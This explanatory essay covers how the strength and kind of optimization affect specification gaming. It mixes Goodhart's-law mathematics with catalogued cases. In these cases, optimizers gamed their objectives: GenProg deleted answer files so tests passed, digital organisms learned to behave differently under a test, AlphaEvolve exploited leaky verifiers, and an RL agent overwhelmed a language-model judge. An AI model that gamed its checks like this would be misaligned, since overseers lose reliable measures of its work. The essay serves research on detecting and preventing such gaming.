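# Satisficing and precise optimizers: how the strength and kind of optimization affect specification gaming

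## Specification gaming and three ways an optimizer can be coarse

Specification gaming is behavior by an AI system that scores well on the objective its designers wrote down but fails at what they wanted. It arises because designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train or select systems for high scores on a measurable proxy, such as points in a game or the rating from a model of human preferences. By the spring of 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from AI research (*Specification gaming*, 2020).

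The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable score that a training or selection process optimizes in place of the true objective. An exploit is a behavior with a high proxy score and a low value under the true objective. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial, error and reward. When the proxy is the reward in RL, people usually call specification gaming "reward hacking".

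The standard case comes from a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners. Most players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that the company's researchers trained on the score. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it kept turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Finishing the race was the true objective and the points were the proxy. The researchers had included the game in a benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect success at finishing the race, which is reasonable for players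 who are trying to win.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn that assumption into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behavior in mind, and that the proxy and the true objective are correlated within that range. This range, the base distribution, is what a system would do before any selection on the proxy, such as human actions or an untuned model's answers. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the base behavior did. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, the true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under human-like driving. Unrestrained RL on average speed produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone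 on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base behavior to about −57,000.

Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so sampling at random from human driving styles would be very unlikely to turn up the exploit that the optimizer found. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good RL algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designers intended. If so, making an optimizer somewhat worse could make it safer. But an algorithm can be worse in several ways, and it is far from obvious that they all help.

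### How search methods choose what to try next

Random search draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution, so past scores don't affect what it tries next. It uses only one number per candidate, its score, and keeps the best candidate. It can still do well. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tried it on 13 Atari games by generating neural networks at random, and it beat the RL method DQN on three of them. In Frostbite, less than an hour of random search found a network that scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

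Best-of-N applies the same idea to a trained model. The model produces N answers to one prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior) don't change.

A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, discards all but the top scorers, and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the survivors. Such and colleagues used a population of a thousand networks, altered them by making small random changes to their weights, and carried the best network into the next generation unaltered. The algorithm uses scores only to rank candidates and doesn't estimate which direction of change would help.

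Evolution strategies (ES) work from one set of weights at a time. At each step, the algorithm makes a batch of copies with random noise added, scores each copy, and shifts the original weights toward the noise that scored well. The shift depends on the size of each score as well as its rank. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that 30 noisy copies per step are enough to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. Such and colleagues class ES with the gradient-based methods, despite its name, because the combined shift approximates the slope of the reward.

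Gradient descent calculates that slope exactly, or nearly so. It uses the formula for the score to compute how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. One evaluation therefore gives separate information about every weight. This requires the score to be a smooth function of the weights, and many proxies are not. For example, a game engine returns points but no slope.

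Policy-gradient RL works with a black-box scorer because it only needs gradients of the system's own action probabilities. The system samples behaviors from its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), receives a score for each, and uses those gradients to make the actions in the better-scoring samples more likely. Two common versions are PPO, which clips each update to keep the new policy near the old one, and GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

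### Weak pressure, low resolution, narrow search

A precise optimizer is a procedure that seeks the option with the highest proxy score it can reach. A procedure can fall short of that in at least three ways.

One way an optimizer can be coarse is by selecting weakly. Selection pressure is how far an optimizer shifts its choices from the base distribution toward high proxy scores. Developers can weaken it by stopping training early or by keeping N small in best-of-N sampling. A satisficer accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold, so it selects weakly when the threshold is low. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution, so it selects weakly when that fraction is large. Selection pressure can also be adjusted more smoothly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a "soft" best-of-N that draws the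 final answer at random from the N candidates, favoring higher scores. It can be set anywhere from ignoring the scores, which gives output like the untuned model's, to ordinary best-of-N.

An optimizer can also have low resolution, meaning that it scores a neighborhood of solutions instead of a single point, as ES does. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that ES maximizes the average reward of many noisy copies of a network, and so favors weights that still work after small random changes. In their humanoid walking task, networks trained with ES were much more robust to such changes than networks trained with policy-gradient RL.

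A made-up example shows why this might matter for gaming. Suppose an exploit scores 100 points, but it survives in only one noisy copy in fifty and the other copies score nothing. The copies average 2 points. A legitimate solution that scores 10 points under almost any small change averages close to 10, so ES moves toward it, while an optimizer that scores single points moves toward the exploit. The argument depends on the exploit being fragile. If it survives in half the copies, they average 50 points and ES moves toward the exploit too. Qiu and colleagues give this kind of averaging as the main reason ES gamed the reward less than RL did in their experiments.

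The remaining way is to restrict the search, either by limiting the optimizer's options or by drawing proposals from a narrow distribution. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders. This is stricter than the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, since a single reversed pair is enough. Skalse and colleagues justify the strictness by noting that nobody can predict which path through the possible policies a training run will take. They prove that if every policy is available, including all randomized ones, the pair is unhackable only if the proxy ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equal. If the choice is restricted to any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair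 always exists.

Their example of a cleaning robot illustrates this. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has a true value of 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore scores 2 on the proxy and has a true value of 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and has a true value of 3. The proxy ranks the worse plan higher. If the robot's program always includes the kitchen, the robot can only choose which other rooms to add. None of the four remaining plans scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value, so the robot can maximize the same proxy fully without gaming it.

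A restriction can also exclude the intended solution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the boat race as a small text grid for language models. Arrow tiles give a visible reward for movement in the right direction, and a hidden score tracks real progress around the track. Before training, their Qwen2.5 models did equally badly on both measures. After GRPO training on the visible reward, the models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth on a single arrow tile, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task, earning a visible reward of about 24 and a hidden score of about 48.

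Unlike the loop in OpenAI's lagoon, the loop in this grid earned no more reward than racing. The trained models stayed in it because they never sampled full laps, and RL can only reinforce what a model tries. Çağatan and Zhao also tried to broaden the sampling. On a companion task, prompts that urged the model to explore only delayed its shift to the unsafe shortcut. A mild bonus for randomness didn't change behavior in the boat race or the other gaming task, and a strong one made the output incoherent. This case is evidence against the simple idea that better search means more gaming, because a wider search might well have found the intended route.

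### Measuring how hard an optimizer has selected

Of these three properties, selection pressure has the best-developed measure. Write P(y) for the chance of option y after optimization and B(y) for its chance under the base distribution. The ratio P(y)/B(y) is the density ratio: how many times more likely the option has become. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the options the optimized system actually produces:

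KL(P‖B) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y)/B(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A KL divergence of zero means that optimization has changed nothing.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has been done. To see why this is reasonable, suppose a selector draws from the base distribution until it gets a sample in some acceptable set, and each draw has probability p of landing there. The KL divergence is then −log p, which is log 16, or about 2.8 nats, if only the top sixteenth of answers is acceptable, and about 6.9 nats if only the top thousandth is.

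Best-of-N does something close to taking the top 1/N of the distribution, and the standard formula for it is slightly lower:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation starts by giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores below it. Ordinary samples have ranks spread evenly over that range, so their density is 1 everywhere. The best of N samples has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density at rank u is N·u^(N−1). This is also the density ratio, because the base density is 1. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-N samples gives log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/N.

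| N | log N | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 16 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 60,000 |

The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 multiplies the computation by more than sixty but the KL divergence by only about three. For this reason, OpenAI describes best-of-N as suitable for a small amount of optimization. In its work on tasks such as summarization, RL typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and matching that with best-of-N would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

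Researchers long treated the formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, selection can at most choose the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large N is. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the N samples almost never contain a repeat, as with long free-form text. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derived the same bound under weaker assumptions and showed that it becomes an equality when scores vary continuously and no two answers have the same score.

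KL divergence can fail to reveal gaming because it is an average and exploits can be rare. Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in a million answers. Best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million, with a KL divergence of up to 1.8 nats. A second optimizer that produces the exploit in one answer out of a hundred, and leaves the relative odds of all other answers unchanged, makes the exploit 10,000 times more likely. Yet its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the other 99 answers in 100 are distributed as before.

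Partly for this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence. It averages the density ratio itself (minus one), without the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. By that measure the second optimizer scores about 100, while Mroueh's bound for best-of-16 is about 7. The two measures rank these optimizers in opposite orders, so anyone who claims that one method "optimizes less" than another needs to specify the measure.

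### Where the three kinds of coarseness come apart

Evolution can optimize a proxy strongly, although people often call it coarse or blind because it uses no gradients. A genetic algorithm that runs for a million generations and keeps only the top scorers each time proposes candidates at random but selects among them strictly. Because the best candidate passes on unaltered, even a fragile exploit can survive from one generation to the next. The genetic algorithm in Such et al. ran for between 348 and 1,834 generations on networks with more than four million weights. With six times as much experience of each game, its score rose in all 13 games and in most had still not leveled off, so the lack of gradients had not put a ceiling on the proxy.

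By contrast, a single step of gradient descent uses far more information than any generation of a genetic algorithm, and its direction is as exact as the mathematics allows, but the step is very small. Some RL methods enforce small steps. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced updates that limit the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. If the limit is 0.01 nats, one update exerts much less pressure than drawing two answers and keeping the better one, which comes to about 0.19 nats by the formula above. Thousands of such updates can add up to much more pressure.

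ES has low resolution but can apply any amount of optimization pressure. If run for long enough, it will reach the top of a blurred version of the proxy, and blurring does not remove a broad exploit. Best-of-60,000 scores individual answers without blur and applies about as much pressure, in nats, as the RL runs OpenAI described, but it can only return answers that the base model already produces. If the base model produces an answer with a probability of one in a trillion, best-of-60,000 returns it with a probability below one in ten million.

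Going without gradients therefore does not make an optimizer coarse in any of these ways. It mainly makes it slower. On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues took about 15 times longer than ES to do slightly worse. This difference in speed can confound comparisons. Given the same amount of computation, a slower method will often have applied less pressure, and an experimenter who then finds less gaming might attribute it to the kind of method, when stopping a faster method early would have reduced gaming just as much.

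Any of the three kinds of coarseness might make specification gaming rarer, or less extreme when it happens, though possibly none does. Those two benefits can occur separately, since a weak optimizer might game a proxy as often as a strong one but lose less true value each time. If gaming depends mainly on pressure, evolution and RL should game about equally once they have moved equally far from the base distribution, by whichever measure of distance is right. If it depends mainly on resolution, ES should game less than policy-gradient RL even at the same proxy score, at least where exploits are fragile. If it depends mainly on the search space, changing the algorithm should have little effect, while changing the starting model, set of actions or simulator should have a large one.

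## What catalogs of specification gaming show about different optimizers

Much of the evidence that evolutionary search games its objectives is anecdotal, as is much of the older evidence about RL. Most of these anecdotes appear in two catalogs from the spring of 2018.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; final version in *Artificial Life*, 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 people. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. Only two of the paper's four categories concern gaming. One covers fitness functions (the usual name for the proxy in evolutionary search) that reward the wrong thing, and the other covers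 bugs in simulators and hardware. The remaining two cover legitimate solutions that nobody expected and parallels with biology.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the other catalog by merging several existing lists, and anyone can suggest additions through an online form. It began with about 30 examples and had roughly doubled by April 2020. One saved copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, so it predates today's coding agents, whose exploits are described in papers about particular models and benchmarks.

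Roughly 25 of the 62 entries come from evolutionary search and 30 from RL. The rest involve other kinds of program, such as Eurisko, which won a fleet-design contest two years in a row in the 1980s by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Fourteen of the evolutionary entries cite Lehman and colleagues, so the two catalogs are far from independent.

### Flaws in the reward, the simulator and the measuring code

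In some cases, the reward described the wrong thing. In others, the reward was reasonable, but the simulator got the physics or rules wrong, or the code that measured the result could be exploited. The boundaries between these kinds of flaw are blurry, but all three occur under both evolution and RL.

Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump as high as possible, but his rewards were flawed. His first proxy was the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, and occasionally a tall, static tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground,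 fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in an RL task in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

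At least one exploit of this sort has appeared under both kinds of optimizer. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures for average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snakelike motion. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began. In 2018 an RL agent that could modify its own body grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*.

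In 1997, Robert Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes exploited a flaw in their simulator. The software was meant to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. The proxy rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a catastrophic stop as a gentle one. Krakovna's list includes a similar RL case from 2021. A model-based algorithm was supposed to make a simulated robot run forward as fast as possible, but it sent the robot spinning and caused an overflow error.

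Agents trained with policy-gradient RL also exploit simulators. In 2019 OpenAI used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, with rewards that depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The agents moved by applying forces to themselves, and the simulator let them do this while standing on a box. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders. They also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders learned to exploit the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

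A case from the Atari game Q\*bert is more relevant to the argument about resolution because the optimizer was a form of ES. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a network to score as many points as possible. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing the game to the second. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, rolling the counter past its limit of 99,999 many times. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug. Since ES should tend not to find fragile exploits, this one was presumably robust enough to survive the noise.

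GenProg repairs programs by evolving their code, using the number of tests a candidate passes as its proxy for a correct repair. It exploited flaws in the code that measured its results. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab gave it a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

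In RL, a person or another model sometimes judges whether the agent has succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated hand trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports a similar failure with a language model as the judge. When the benchmark's automatic verifier was used as the reward for RL, the agent learned to fill its final action on search tasks with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept wrong results. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped the exploit in later experiments.

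### How AlphaEvolve exploited its verifiers

Most of the evolutionary cases above are old, and their optimizers changed candidates at random. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to make the changes. It keeps a population of computer programs, scores each with an evaluator the user supplies, and has the model write new versions of the better ones.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited artifacts of the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. In particular, it exploited leaky verifiers that checked a condition at only finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many, such as a function being positive everywhere. It also exploited verifiers that relied on answers from cheap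 and unreliable language models.

Their clearest example is the first problem they attempted. It asks how large a function's overlap with a shifted copy of itself can be, at the worst shift t between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximize is

min over t of ∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Earlier mathematicians had proved that the quantity AlphaEvolve was trying to maximize can't exceed 0.411, and had found a function that reaches about 0.37. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that the evaluator integrated wrongly, which produced an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths if they tried again. The integrals of these functions reduce to finite sums, so the evaluator would not miss anything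 between the points it samples.

Some of the other problems needed more exact arithmetic. One scored a function by the last point where it changes sign. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers, so it can miss a shallow dip below zero far out. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but leaky floating-point verifier with a slower one that used exact fractions. They needed both extended precision and exact fractions to define a verifier for a related bound on how densely spheres can be packed. They kept the check fast for a problem about polynomials by testing a limited number of points during the search, then repeated it on a finer grid afterward.

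Other users of the system had similar problems. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) wanted a function that measures how complicated a geometric singularity is and falls as a standard procedure simplifies it. In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited signals that changed over time, such as a running count of the by-products the procedure had created. A function can fall as required by tracking such a count, without measuring the singularity. Bérczi then restricted the inputs to a fixed set of features of the current state and required identical inputs to give identical outputs.

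Even a perfect score could reflect a weak set of tests. One evolved function passed all 71 test singularities, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to the conjecture based on it, so he enlarged the set to 100 and searched again. For a later project, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), he ran about ten experiments on each problem instead of one long one, partly so that he could close loopholes between runs. The evaluator typically scrambled each test case at random in several ways that should make no mathematical difference, and counted only the worst result or something close to it. Such precautions are spreading to other projects, including a platform described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), where AI agents work on open problems. Many of its verifiers are modeled on AlphaEvolve's, with added checks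 for invalid submissions.

AlphaEvolve selects programs by evolution, but it is hardly a coarse optimizer. In its usual mode, each program in the population is a search procedure that may examine millions of candidates within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. On one problem, the evolved programs used gradient-based methods. Its cheating is therefore weak evidence of what selection and random variation would do alone.

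### Whether evolutionary search games less

Sims and Feldt relied on random variation and selection, without gradients or a language model to suggest changes, and their systems still exploited the reward and the simulator. GenProg exploited the measuring code. These older cases show that gradient-free search is not safe in itself.

Many exploits in the catalogs are crude, which also weakens one reason for expecting a poorer optimizer to be safer, namely that it would miss intricate exploits. The hide-and-seek agents fit that reasoning, but a tall tower or an empty list is much easier to produce than a creature that jumps or a program that sorts. Lehman and colleagues remark that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole than to achieve the intended outcome. Where that is so, a weak optimizer will tend to reach the exploit first. Feldt's nearly perfect landings, for example,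 appeared at the very start of the search. Stopping such a search early may leave the designer with only the exploit.

Evolution can get around even a pass/fail test. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms that competed by copying themselves, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Any other mutant survived, so doing more than passing brought no advantage. Organisms evolved that recognized the test's unchanging inputs and stopped copying during it. Ofria then made the inputs random, as in the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing, and could then copy itself faster than its rivals. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates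 along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Nearly all the fixes in these accounts changed the reward, the simulator, the tests or the set of permitted solutions. Sims, Krcah, Feldt and the users of GenProg did not try selecting less strictly or stopping sooner, so the catalogs contain almost no evidence about whether weaker optimization would have helped.

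Evolution may still game specifications less often than RL. The catalogs cannot confirm or refute this weaker claim, because they list only individual cases and don't measure how often each method games its specification.

### Why the cases do not give rates

The saved copy of Krakovna's list has 25 evolutionary entries and 30 RL entries, but these counts can't be turned into rates because nobody knows how many experiments they came from. If there had been, for example, 1,000 evolutionary experiments and 10,000 with RL, evolution would have gamed its objective in 2.5 percent of its experiments and RL in 0.3 percent. Swapping the two totals would reverse the order. *Specification Gaming Examples* has columns for the title, description, images, authors and sources of each case, but none for the optimizer, the number of runs or the runs in which nothing went wrong.

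The entries are also a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, chosen partly for surprise. Krakovna's introduction to her list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, limits the list to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. Publicity also affects the count. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions that the list received a number of new submissions after it got attention. More than half of the evolutionary entries are there because one group of researchers asked a mailing list for stories. The totals might look quite different if someone had made the same appeal to RL researchers.

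Whether researchers report an exploit also depends on their goals. Lehman and colleagues explain that people who study evolution have tended to see exploits as a frustrating distraction, fix the bug and pass the story on by word of mouth. In RL, Krakovna and colleagues observe, researchers who use a game to compare algorithms don't mind whether the agent won through a loophole, so an exploit can enter the literature as a high score. Some exploits are also easier to notice than others. Feldt grew suspicious because his results were too good, and Krcah had to watch his creatures to see what they were doing. Both might have missed an exploit that raised the score by a tenth, so the catalogs probably overstate how extreme gaming usually is.

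Finally, the two kinds of optimizer worked on different problems. In the same copy, the agents that fooled learned models of human preferences were all RL agents, because researchers were using RL to train on such models. The circuits that exploited quirks of physical hardware all came from evolution, including one that was supposed to be an oscillator but instead worked as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers who evolved circuits on real hardware never ran RL on the same task, so these examples don't show that evolution is better than RL at finding such exploits.

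### What a useful catalog would record

A catalog that supported comparisons between optimizers would list every run on a fixed set of tasks, including runs without gaming. Each entry would name the optimizer and its settings, the starting model or population, and the options available to the search. It would also give the number of candidates scored and, where possible, the distance from the base distribution, so that readers could compare methods at equal optimization pressure. Tracking both the proxy and an independent measure of the true objective throughout each run would let readers distinguish how often a method leads to gaming from how much true value is lost. The people checking for exploits would need to apply the same rule to every run, ideally without knowing which optimizer had produced it.

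*Veritas* (2026), a benchmark audit, reports how many tasks its auditors examined as well as how many had flaws. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted output that a review judged defective, as did those for 3 of 70 tasks in a related science benchmark. The auditors counted a flaw only after running a counterexample against the real verifier. They also tested their language-model auditor on two verifiers, and it reported nothing in the one written to be correct and found the defect planted in the other.

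These rates, about 9 and 4 percent of tasks, measure how common flawed tests are, not how often a given optimizer would find the flaws. Tasks with known flaws are good for measuring the latter, because researchers can run evolution, best-of-N and RL on the same tasks and count how often each one ends up exploiting the flaw.

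## Why selecting harder on a proxy can lower true value

The case for optimizing less hard is that selecting harder on a proxy eventually lowers the true value of what is picked. The proxy tracks the true objective on ordinary options, or the designers would not have chosen it. It is less accurate on unusual options, which nobody had in mind when choosing it, and harder selection picks options that are more unusual. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control, and people now call this pattern Goodhart's law.

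*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can give three answers, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true value with a spurious feature and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Suppose the model gives the worst answer 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The proxy then correlates positively with true value across the model's answers. A single sample has an average true value of 0.75, and choosing the highest-scoring of four samples (best-of-4) raises that to 0.86. But best-of-64 lowers it to 0.66, and best-of-1,000 returns the worst answer almost every time, for a value of 0.40.

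Each step of this argument can fail. The proxy may mislead even on ordinary options, so that even a little selection does harm. It may also be accurate everywhere. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can rank the options for a particular task perfectly, even if it leaves a lot out. Harder selection won't necessarily reach unusual options, since the top-scoring option may be a common one. Even if every premise holds, true value may not fall, because it can grow along with the proxy's error.

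### When the error is independent of the true value

The simplest model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V the true value and X the error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores u then has an expected true value of u/2, because V and X have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average.

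In this model, best-of-16 picks an option with an average score of about 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises these to about 4.6 and 2.3. The average error nearly doubles, as expected from the argument, but so does the average true value. Selecting harder still helps, although true value rises only about half as much as the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that are correlated with the true value. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value at a high score u is about

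u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is u/2 again. The sign of a + c is also the sign of the correlation between proxy and true value across all options. So if everything is jointly normal and selecting on the proxy raises expected true value among ordinary options, selecting harder keeps raising it. Expected true value can rise and then fall only under some other distribution.

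Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy are one possible reason. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. In the made-up example below, true value is standard normal in both columns. The normal error is also standard normal, while the heavy-tailed error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

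| Share of options kept, by proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top thousandth | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top millionth | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, one option in a thousand has an error above 10, but fewer than one in a billion trillion has a true value above 10. Nearly every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error, and its true value is close to average. Yet across all options, the heavy-tailed proxy has the higher correlation with true value, about 0.76 against 0.71. A designer who compared the two proxies on ordinary options would choose the heavy-tailed one, which is worse for strict selection.

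Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns. They consider only options that score above a threshold on the proxy, then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value returns to the average of the base distribution. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

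The effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on whether the true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if both have power-law tails and the true value's is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options. If true value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the true value of the selected options rises as selection gets harder, then falls back to where it started. For such errors, the paper suggests keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. That is about half of all options at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

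That rule is much too cautious in other cases. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both true value and error power-law tails, with the heavier tail on the error, selection began to lower true value only when it kept about one option in four million. If the error is exponential and true value is limited, true value stops rising past a certain point but does not fall.

If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, selecting on it can't make the outcome worse than no selection, however heavy-tailed the errors are. A higher true value always makes a high score more likely, so any method that favors high scores also favors high true values, if only slightly. Independent errors therefore can't explain the result in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, where the optimized cars did far worse than the base behavior.

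### Why a small KL divergence need not protect

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train a language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the original model. For any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit.

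For example, with the heavy-tailed error from the table, about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises the average proxy score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original policy is roughly 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or about 0.15 nats after a small correction, which is less than for drawing two answers and keeping the better one.

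Exploiting more extreme errors requires even less KL divergence. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, and its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. In both cases nearly all answers are the same as before, so the true value can stay almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, a very high proxy score with no gain in true value, "catastrophic Goodhart".

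The trick doesn't work when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above x were e⁻ˣ, producing errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of answers would take about 10 nats of KL divergence, and so would producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000. At the same divergence, errors 1,000 times larger can occur only about one-thousandth as often, so making them larger doesn't raise the average error.

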